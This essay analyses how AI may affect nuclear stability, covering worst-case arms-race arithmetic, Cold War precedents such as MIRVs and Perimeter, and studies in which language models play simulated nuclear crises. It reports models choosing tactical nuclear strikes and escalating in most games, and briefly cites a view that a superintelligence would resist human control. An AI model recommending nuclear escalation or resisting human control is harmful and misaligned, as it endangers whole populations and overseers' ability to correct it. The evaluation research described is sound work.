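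### Why AI is hard to judge from outside

Jervis noticed that a state that only wants to retaliate could show this by giving up research on hunting submarines, but it needs that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. This problem applies even more strongly to AI. A state that wants to know whether AI could find its mobile launchers has to build software that finds mobile launchers, and it could then use that software to search a rival's territory.

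A state may alarm others even when it openly names its target. Geist and Lohn point out that the United States wants to be able to track the launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China fear that the same technology could develop into a threat to them. Unlike a radar built to watch North Korea, which has a fixed position and a limited range, tracking software can work on images of any country, although it may need retraining.

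Outsiders also have trouble deciding which AI to count toward a rival's military strength. Private companies do most AI research, as participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted. A Chinese planner who reads about a new American commercial model must guess how much of its ability will reach the US Navy. That guess is harder because many ordinary military networks feed the nuclear forces, as Shanahan describes.

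### Planning for the worst

Suppose countries A and B each have 80 missiles and want only to be sure that 60 of them would survive a first strike. Each missile fired has a 25 percent chance of destroying one of the other side's missiles. An attack with all 80 would destroy about 20 and leave about 60, so neither country needs more.

Each then learns that the other is developing AI to track launchers. A's analysts think B's software will probably raise the 25 percent to 40, but they can't rule out 70. A may lose its ability to retaliate if it plans for 40 and the true figure is 70, whereas it only wastes money if it plans for 70 and the true figure is lower. New missiles also take years to build, while B can change its software in days, so A has to allow for software B hasn't written yet. A therefore plans for 70 percent, and B does too, for the same reasons.

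To keep 60 missiles after an attack by a rival with R missiles, each now thinks it needs 60 + 0.7 × R.

| Step | Who builds | Rival's missiles | Missiles the builder thinks it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 116 |
| 2 | B | 116 | 141 |
| 3 | A | 141 | 159 |
| 4 | B | 159 | 171 |
| End | Both | 200 | 200 |

Each country ends the race with 200 missiles, having paid for 120 more, and calculates that it is as safe as before, because 60 would still survive an attack. If neither program works and an attack would still destroy 25 percent of the missiles, each country would actually have 150 left, but neither would know it.

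If both had planned for the likely figure of 40 percent, they would have stopped at 100 missiles each. So 100 of the 120 extra missiles on each side come from planning for the worst estimate instead of the likely one. The buildup would have no stopping point if each side feared that one attacking missile could destroy, on average, one or more of its own, as a missile with several accurate warheads might.

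Instead of building, A could keep its 80 missiles and rely on launch on warning, which is quicker and much cheaper. The introduction to a 2026 Texas National Security Review roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that threatened states might also buy weapons for preemptive strikes. Those weapons would make the rival's forces less safe in turn.

Uncertainty about a rival's decision software could especially lead states to put their forces on higher alert. If state B suspects that state A's software will recommend firing early, adding missiles in vulnerable places won't help B much, but being ready to fire sooner might seem to. State A could promise that people will make the decision, but other states may have no means of verifying human control, according to the memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

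The memo also warns that AI able to track nuclear forces could set off an arms race if states came to doubt their second-strike capability. The example of A and B shows how this could happen between two states that want only safety. It doesn't show how often real governments reason this way, and finance ministries usually object to the cost of planning for 70 percent.

### Poseidon

Russia developed its nuclear torpedo Poseidon out of fear of a rival's technology. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian television revealed the weapon in November 2015, when cameras lingered on a supposedly secret slide prepared for President Putin. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide showed a reactor-powered vehicle 1.6 metres across, with a range of up to 10,000 kilometres.

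Geist and Lohn infer that Russia probably intended Poseidon as a last-ditch way to retaliate. In their account, Russian leaders feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences, which Russia could not match, could together leave it unable to respond to a first strike. In March 2018, Putin publicly gave a similar but narrower explanation, presenting Poseidon and several other weapons as an answer to American missile defence and to Washington's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defences.

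Neither explanation depends on American AI. AI made the response possible, since the torpedo has to steer itself, but the fear came from interceptors and accurate missiles. Geist and Lohn think, however, that worry about AI-assisted tracking contributes to Russia's wider anxiety about its forces, and they cite a heated debate in the Russian military press about the country's vulnerabilities.

Poseidon, which Western observers saw as a doomsday weapon, would be a poor choice for a surprise attack on missiles because it would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres at about 100 km/h, the speed Geist and Lohn suggest. By Jervis's definition it is a retaliatory weapon, and the United States does not need more warheads to offset it. The Sarmat missile is more likely to prompt a build-up because each carries several warheads, which makes it suitable for a first strike as well as for retaliation.

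### China's build-up

Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe China's stockpile as the fastest-growing in the world. They cite estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,309 for Russia.

The Chinese government's stated reasons do not include a rival's AI. The November 2025 white paper, as quoted by Saalman, says that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and wants to deter others from using or threatening nuclear weapons. It calls for better early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response. "Missile penetration" suggests concern about missile defence. Early warning combined with rapid response could allow China to launch before incoming warheads landed, though this is inferred from the capabilities.

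The best evidence of Chinese concern about AI is a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises. The report said that AI reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would be able to track mobile launchers. It argued that AI could do harm merely by weakening the credibility of retaliation, and that states might respond by developing more dangerous weapons. The resulting arms race could push states to deploy unsafe AI.

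Academics wrote the report, though, and Saalman notes that Chinese analyses of this kind draw on Western writing. Their argument closely resembles the one in Geist and Lohn's study of the same year, including the suggestions that a defender could attack the enemy's sensors or use adversarial networks to fool them. The report may therefore reflect what Chinese scholars were reading more than what Chinese planners feared.

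The Tsinghua report also suggested strengthening missile silos as a remedy. Three years later, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in China. Fear of AI tracking is one possible reason for building them. Silo locations are already known, so better tracking software doesn't make silos more vulnerable, and a state that had lost faith in hiding its launchers might well choose them. But a state might also build silos to have more missiles ready to fire, to force an attacker to use up warheads, or to catch up with its rivals.

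*The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that the nuclear order has fundamentally shifted, partly because of China's build-up. CNAS argues that this build-up and advances in military AI must now be considered together, but it doesn't claim that one caused the other. Mennesson and Harjani also point to a domestic factor, the concentration of power around Xi Jinping, and say it is unclear how much influence remains with the Chinese nuclear scientists who used to argue for restraint.

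A state's military purchases give some indication of what it fears. A state that fears having its weapons tracked should invest in decoys, quieter submarines and more dispersal, while one that fears missile defence should invest in more warheads and devices that confuse interceptors. Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia all want larger deployed arsenals and "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. The demand for those tactical weapons has little to do with whether AI can find a launcher.

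### Older causes and secure arsenals

The main objection to blaming AI is that these programmes began before modern AI mattered much and have other explanations. Russian television showed Poseidon, for example, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI started the current build-ups, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will prolong them, because AI could renew the old fear of a disarming strike just as states decide what to do without New START. Nobody can yet say how many warheads, if any, a government has built because of a rival's AI.

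Secure arsenals may also stop a race before it gets far. Suppose A puts 60 missiles on submarines that B's missiles can't hit. A then needs only those 60, however many B builds. B still fears A's software and needs 60 + 0.7 × 60, or 102, and both can stop there. Jervis makes the same argument about submarines and adds that a state can offset a rival's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protection. He estimated in 1978 that the United States devoted less than 1 percent of its national income to deterring a direct attack.

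The Cold War fits this argument poorly, because both superpowers kept building weapons long after each could retaliate. Part of the reason was that the United States also had to convince its allies that it would defend them. Geist and Lohn quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who thought it took 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. The resulting large American arsenal made Soviet leaders fear a first strike. Jervis also concedes that governments may treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, and so want to match a rival even when they are safe.

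AI could also make arsenals more secure. NTI lists "deterrence resilience and arms race stability" among the opportunities that AI and other commercial technologies offer. If AI produced better decoys, for instance, A and B could go back to expecting smaller losses without building more weapons. States that already trust their second-strike forces would find it easiest not to build more, and Horowitz expects them to take fewer risks with AI as well.

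### What transparency would cost

If fear of the worst case drives a build-up, disclosure should reduce it only if the truth is less frightening than what each side had assumed. If A and B could convince each other that their software would never do better than 40 percent, both would stop at 100 missiles instead of 200. But if the real figure were 80 percent, disclosing it would lead both to want 300.

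The owner of a tracking system also has reasons to keep its performance secret. Admitting that the system fails would give up any concessions a rival might have made out of fear, and explaining how a working system operates would help the rival fool it. A state that publishes tests of how well its own launchers hide may show an attacker where to look, and a small nuclear power has the most to lose from this.

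Mennesson and Harjani find that the US and Chinese 2025 AI plans do not mention nuclear command, and they ask whether this reflects neglect or deliberate ambiguity. Talks might correct neglect, but they would probably do less to change deliberate ambiguity, because a government that chose it has already judged it worth the suspicion it causes.

Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. This would help most with decision software, where a rival wants to know which tasks people still do. It would provide little information about tracking, and a government could change its software soon after an audit. Saalman proposes starting talks with specific functions of AI, such as diagnostics or reconnaissance, because technical and industry reports already make these easier to compare across countries than official policy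 does.

Participants in RAND's second workshop suggested monitoring sensor platforms instead of the AI. Since tracking depends on sensors, a rival that knew how many radar satellites and drones a state had could estimate the most that state could track without inspecting any code. States would hesitate to reveal exactly where their sensors were, since that would expose the gaps between them. The estimate would also have to account for commercial satellites, whose owners sell images to governments.

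## What earlier technologies did to nuclear stability

People on every side of the AI debate argue from precedent. Optimists can cite missile submarines, which made retaliation more certain, and pessimists can cite missiles with several warheads, which made silos easier to destroy. People who tried to predict the effects of such technologies often foresaw one effect and missed another.

### Missile submarines

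The American submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with Polaris nuclear missiles in November 1960, and by 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines. American planners expected the submarines to make a surprise attack pointless, because the Soviet Union could not find and destroy them. Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to destroy hardened silos, so they let the United States retaliate without adding much to its ability to strike first, as Ellsberg had recommended.

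This expectation held up well for the United States but less well for the Soviet Union, whose noisier submarines the US Navy could often trail. Soviet submarines still made Soviet retaliation more certain, but they also threatened American bombers. In the 1970s, submarines patrolling off the American coasts could hit some bomber bases within about ten minutes, before many of the planes could take off.

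The Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, gave American submarines the accuracy to destroy missile silos. The submarines are still very hard to find, but Russian planners now also have to treat them as a possible first-strike weapon.

### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring platform, which releases them one at a time towards different targets. The United States put MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. Officials justified them mainly as a way to get through Soviet missile defences. Critics warned that they would make a first strike more attractive and start a new round of the arms race.

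A simple calculation shows why the critics worried. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

| Warheads per missile | Attack | Attacker has left | Victim has left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 missiles, one warhead per silo | Nothing | 200 missiles with 200 warheads |
| 10 | 200 missiles, two warheads per silo | 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads | 40 missiles with 400 warheads |

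If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and ends up weaker than its victim, but if each carries ten, the attacker ends up with 20 times as many warheads as the victim. This advantage also requires accuracy. If each warhead had only a 20 percent chance of destroying a silo, the attack with ten-warhead missiles would leave the victim with 640 missiles and 6,400 warheads.

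Critics of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several independently targeted warheads, were right about the arms race. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. Its strategic warheads roughly doubled in number during the 1970s, although the number of missiles hardly changed. The Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, with up to ten warheads on some missiles, and American officials began to fear that a Soviet strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States first deployed MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully.

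Neither side attacked, however. MIRVs are less of a problem on submarines, because an enemy can't easily find a submarine and destroy all its warheads at once. Geist and Lohn explain that Western strategists object mainly to large silo missiles with several warheads, which are useful in a first strike and are attractive targets for one. The second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. The United States still cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014.

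MIRVs also created a verification problem similar to the one AI poses. Satellites can count silos but can't see how many warheads each missile carries. American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1979 that if a type of missile had ever been flight-tested with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. This rule relied on flight tests, which both sides could watch, whereas a government can test tracking software indoors, where other countries can't see it.

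### Early-warning satellites and computers

Until about 1970, the United States relied on radars that would have given roughly 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Infrared satellites nearly doubled that. American officials expected the satellites to give bomber crews more time to take off and to provide a second source of information if the radars or computers made a mistake.

Early-warning satellites both strengthened and weakened nuclear stability. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers used satellite data to check what their computers were showing. But the extra minutes of warning also made it more practical to launch silo missiles before enemy warheads arrived, just as missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) were making silos more vulnerable.

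Warning satellites also gained a role in conventional war. During the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites detected Iraqi missile launches, which gave troops and civilians some warning. The warnings probably saved lives, but using the satellites this way further entangled conventional and nuclear forces.

Schelling suggested that a country might gain by improving its enemy's warning system. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, which would have come close to his idea, but the centre never opened.

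### Locks against unauthorized use

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the allied crews from using them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

Supporters expected coded locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, while some officers feared that the codes would not arrive in a war. No one is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority before or since the locks were introduced in 1962, so the record can't show how much they helped.

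The value of coded locks also depends on how the armed forces use them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force has denied this. The US Navy had no coded locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, partly because it was difficult to get codes to submarines at sea.

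Locks on nuclear weapons reduce the risk of unauthorized use but can increase the risk of attack. If only a few leaders hold the codes, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing them. Giving commanders the codes in advance removes that hope but weakens the protection against unauthorized use.

American officials described the locks publicly in 1962, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. This was safe because knowing that a weapon has a lock does not help an enemy destroy it. Governments might similarly be able to share some methods for testing AI, though not the workings of tracking software.

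### Perimeter

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", that would have fired its surviving land-based missiles if it lost contact with the political leadership. It seems to have instead chosen Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and kept people involved.

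The usual account of how Perimeter worked comes largely from former Soviet officers and engineers:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker.
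5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Specialists disagree about whether the officers would have had a real choice or would merely have carried out standing orders. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union ever completed the sensor network, and what the current version does. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media reports that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, but no independent evidence confirms this. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), the strategist Iskander Rehman calls the system "semiautomated" and says that Moscow has reportedly kept it.

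The best argument that Perimeter reduced the risk of war is that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to find out whether a warning was real. No public record shows whether Soviet leaders felt less pressure to fire. Perimeter also did little to deter the United States while Moscow kept it secret, and it became publicly known in the West only in 1993.

Official language about automation can be hard to interpret. In 2022, North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Rehman takes this as a sign of possible interest in full automation, but the wording could also refer to standing orders for officers.

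### The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment

While the Soviet Union tried to guarantee retaliation, the United States explored AI for counterforce. The Soviet Union had begun deploying nuclear missiles on trucks and trains. The American war plan took months to revise, so it was of little use against targets that could move within hours. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, the expert-system project mentioned earlier, was meant to speed up this planning. Crewed B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans, and the software would not have controlled any weapons.

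Geist and Lohn think that the experiment and the other systems planned alongside it would have severely threatened the survival of the Soviet arsenal if they had all worked. But the AI of the time was not good enough.

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe similar problems in a large computing programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. Software built for a single job often worked and found military uses, but expert systems never became the general tools DARPA had hoped for. By 1990 the programme had made some progress in machine vision but no breakthrough. Its best-known speech program recognised 1,000 words with 94 percent accuracy, but DARPA still had nothing that could understand speech in noisy, stressful conditions.

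The failure of the 1980s is weak evidence about what AI can do now, though sceptics can cite it as a warning against believing promises about AI. Software that plans attacks on mobile missiles depends on other software or people to recognise the missiles in images, and machine vision has improved greatly since 1990. The failure is stronger evidence that the United States wanted this capability long before the technology could provide it.

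### Talmadge's study of escalation

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examines three Cold War cases involving new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and ways of attacking command systems. She doubts that new technology is the main cause of escalation that would otherwise not happen. She considers it more likely to be an "intervening variable", meaning that leaders escalate for political or military reasons and technology makes this easier or faster.

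South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* summarises one of her cases, NATO's 1954 strategy MC 48. The strategy threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the weapons needed to carry it out were still rudimentary. As the weapons improved, Western leaders became more cautious about using them. If new weapons had been driving the threats, we would expect the threats to have grown instead.

However, Soviet weapons improved during the same years, and Western leaders may have become more cautious because the Soviet Union could do more damage in return. The case shows that a government can acquire a capability without becoming more aggressive, but it does not show how much a rival's technology matters.

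South Asian Voices applies the argument to India and Pakistan. Pakistan's 1999 operation at Kargil, in disputed Kashmir, came a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, but its plan and aims predated the tests. India had no advanced Rafale fighters when it bombed a target in Pakistan in 2019, though its prime minister later said it had felt their absence. The article adds that Cold War lessons may not fully apply there, because the two countries are neighbours with unequal forces, and even a small technical improvement could make the weaker side fear a first strike.

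Talmadge's findings fit Kroenig's view that politics matters more than technology. But they concern escalation in a war that has already begun, so they have little bearing on whether faulty warning software could start one in peacetime.

### What the cases support

Talmadge, Todd Sechser and Neil Narang edited the journal issue that contained her study. In their introduction, as quoted by Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*, they argue that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict". They expect new technologies to have varied and even contradictory effects. The five historical cases support the second claim well. Submarines protected one side's ability to retaliate while threatening the other's bombers, and locks made unauthorized use harder while making leaders a more tempting target.

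Grauer objects that the articles in the issue mostly consider technologies one at a time, although armed forces will use them together. The Cold War supports his objection. MIRVs made missile silos more vulnerable, and satellites gave leaders enough warning to consider launching their missiles before losing them. A study of either technology alone could have missed the resulting pressure to launch quickly.

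The number of weapons can also change a technology's effect. Grauer describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which investment in cyber weapons helps attackers at first and defenders later. Adding precision-guided missiles, by contrast, would mostly keep helping attackers. A small trial of an AI system may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when both sides use it widely.

None of the precedents matches AI in every respect.

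| Technology | What it shares with AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Their value depends on the contest between hiding and finding | Rivals can count them, and they take years to build |
| MIRVs | Satellites can't see the improvement | Flight tests revealed it |
| Warning satellites and computers | They judge an attack from incomplete data | Programmers wrote the rules, so faults were easier to trace |
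| Coded locks | They affect how much control leaders keep | A lock does one job that engineers can test thoroughly |
| Perimeter | It may transfer part of a nuclear decision to a machine | By most accounts, it needed evidence of nuclear explosions first |

The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War does not show that these technologies were safe, because a long peace is compatible with a wide range of annual risks of war. The two superpowers introduced all five technologies between 1960 and 1985, while their relations repeatedly worsened and improved, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one technology.

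### Comparing AI with the bomb

Other writers compare AI with nuclear weapons themselves. Rehman finds the comparison partly useful, because Cold War strategists thought hard about mutual vulnerability and escalation. But he points out that new AI capabilities may be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. After the Soviet test of 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, but no similar method exists for detecting a software breakthrough.

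Even physical evidence of the Soviet bomb did not persuade everyone. In a 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes that well after 1949, President Harry Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A government might be at least as slow to recognise a rival's progress in AI.

Panda identifies another difference in what governments can control. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can specify how much of either is cause for concern. Computing power is a much poorer measure of how dangerous an AI system is, because data, training methods and design also matter. Private companies also control much of that computing power, whereas states have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

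Panda and Rehman both say that AI may also spread more like electricity than like the atomic bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima made it immediately clear to the world that warfare had changed. If armed forces adopt AI gradually, there may be no single event that prompts governments to reconsider their nuclear plans.

Panda also argues that the Cuban missile crisis became so dangerous largely because of misperception, poor communication and the way organisations behaved. He would therefore examine the safety culture of the organisations that use AI as well as the software. He adds that experts still disagree about the lessons of the nuclear age, including whether governments can control escalation once it begins.

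## How the answer changes from narrow to general AI

Most predictions about AI and nuclear war assume a level of AI capability without stating it. One writer may be thinking of software that sorts satellite images, and another of a machine more intelligent than any human commander. They will disagree about the risk even if they agree about everything else.

### RAND's four courses of AI progress

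Geist and Lohn did spell out the possibilities. In 2018 they described four courses that AI might take by 2040.

| Course | What happens | Effect on nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | Techniques or hardware reach their limits, or funding dries up | Minor changes |
| Breakthrough, then setbacks | AI improves suddenly, then hits a ceiling such as the limits of its hardware | AI beats people at some tasks but still makes mistakes |
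| Steady gains | Chips, data and algorithms improve a little every year | Much the same as after a breakthrough |
| Superintelligence | Machines far surpass people, perhaps within hours | AI saves or destroys humanity, so nuclear planning hardly matters |

They wrote mainly about the middle two, which seemed to have more support among experts, and thought the extremes had "only limited relevance" to nuclear warfare.

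Events up to late 2026 fit the middle courses best. Commercial models already write long pieces of advice on escalation, which Geist and Lohn thought AI might partly do by 2040, although nobody has shown that the advice is good. Even if progress stopped today, nuclear planners would face a different situation than in 2018, because LLMs are already spreading through ordinary military networks. Geist and Lohn noted that AI might plateau only after considerable progress, and that such a plateau would raise many of the same problems.

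Their reason for setting superintelligence aside is less convincing now. They considered what would happen once it existed, but a government might use force earlier because it believed a rival was about to build it. This could happen even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

The three camps at RAND's workshops also disagreed about superintelligence. Complacents doubted it would ever exist but thought that, if it did, it would probably be safer than people. Alarmists thought it was bound to exist eventually and likely to destroy humanity. Subversionists, who thought an enemy could make ordinary AI fail, expected a superintelligence to resist both sabotage and human control.

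### What language models add

Engineers can check whether a narrow system has correctly identified missile launchers in satellite images. An LLM can summarise a crisis, draft several plans and argue for one of them. Nobody can check that advice in the same way, even afterwards, because nobody sees what would have happened if the leader had done something else. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy most by changing how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

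An LLM's wording can also make a drastic step sound moderate. In one simulated crisis, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and described it as "a controlled but decisive matching move". An officer trained to doubt a warning light may find a well-argued paragraph harder to question, though the automation bias experiments described earlier didn't test this.

Testers who can't judge whether a model's answer is right can still check whether it gives the same answer each time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs 9,514 prompts, five times each. The prompts came from 151 scenarios that two international relations specialists wrote. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and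 a non-nuclear option in others.

A consistent model is not necessarily safe. Of the eight models in these scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Rare answers are the hardest to catch. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 2 percent of its answers to a question, testers need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Rewording the question could change the rate, so they would have to test each wording separately.

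### The first crisis simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run invented countries in a series of games. According to Stanford HAI, a Stanford University research institute, on each turn a model had to explain its reasoning and then could choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear launches. A separate LLM worked out the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use.

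The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with human players. They had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked LLMs to simulate teams of such players. The LLMs' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it can't show whether either group would have used nuclear weapons. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

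### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

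On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

The next table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
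|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, which is a milder result. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

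Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless makes it hold back until defeat is certain. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

The LessWrong forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the simulated accidents. After some nuclear-level moves, the software replaced the model's choice with one that was one to three steps more severe, never a milder one. This happened 46 times and produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both in GPT-5.2's row of the table. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

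The scoring is a bigger problem because it gave a player trying to win a reason to escalate that a real leader may not have. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but no population had to live with the result.

Counting whole games also makes nuclear use look more routine than counting moves. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or worse, in at most 11 percent of its moves. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 moves. If every move had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games of that length would contain at least one.

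### Is the model or the game to blame?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation but did not see it at first. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

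League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question. Even if a game leads to nuclear war half the time, there is about a one-in-eight chance that three runs would produce none. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying the goals and the menu of actions separately.

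Jensen and colleagues used a much larger sample but a simpler task, a single multiple-choice question with no opponent. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. The new version may behave differently, but the change from a long contest to a single question seems at least as likely to explain the gap.

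The rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) posed the same game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and that a launch would bring no retaliation. This removes deterrence, so the rates are weak evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers.

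The eight models in the benchmark also chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). That may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. But an American officer might ask an LLM to play North Korea to estimate how likely an attack is. If the model is more aggressive than North Korea really is, the officer's estimate (p in Ellsberg's formula) will be too high.

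### From a game to the risk of war

None of these rates is a probability of war, because that also depends on how often severe crises happen, whether leaders see an LLM's advice, and whether the advice changes what they do.

Suppose a country faces a severe crisis in 2 percent of years and its leader would use nuclear weapons in 5 percent of such crises. The annual risk is then 0.1 percent. If AI advice raised the 5 percent to 6, the annual risk would rise to 0.12 percent. If the advice lowered it to 4, the risk would fall to 0.08 percent. A simulation in which LLMs play both leaders doesn't measure how advice would change a human leader's decisions, because a leader might ignore a model that always recommends a strike, or might follow it only when already determined to attack.

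A model that never recommends a nuclear strike could still make war more likely. In the earlier hypothetical crisis between countries A and B, the damaging advice from A's software was to attack a radar with conventional weapons, so a benchmark that counted only nuclear recommendations would have given the software a perfect score.

A better experiment would give the same crisis to many teams of officials, let a randomly chosen half consult an LLM, and compare what the teams decided. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and for experts to answer the scenarios from their study. Such studies would still use games, but they would measure how the advice affects people.

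### A sudden advantage from AGI

AGI would raise different problems, and writers disagree about what it is. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life. The important question for nuclear war is whether a system could quickly give one country a large military advantage that its rivals could not match.

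The advantage could come from counterforce, missile defence or cyberattack, and these could reinforce one another. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 40, still enough for terrible retaliation. If defences then stop 90 percent of those, about 4 get through. Having both capabilities might therefore tempt an attacker who would not be tempted by either one alone.

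Even if general AI designed a much better interceptor or undersea sensor, building and deploying it would still require factories, tests and ships, which would give a rival years to respond. A cyberweapon needs much less building, so a sudden advantage seems more plausible there, particularly against the networks that carry warnings and orders. But an attacker could hardly rehearse on the real system, and submarine crews with sealed orders might retaliate even if the attack succeeded.

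Some limits would apply to any machine. A smarter program would still face the obstacles to tracking discussed earlier, such as seawater, which blocks radar. Geist published a RAND paper in 2025 called *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

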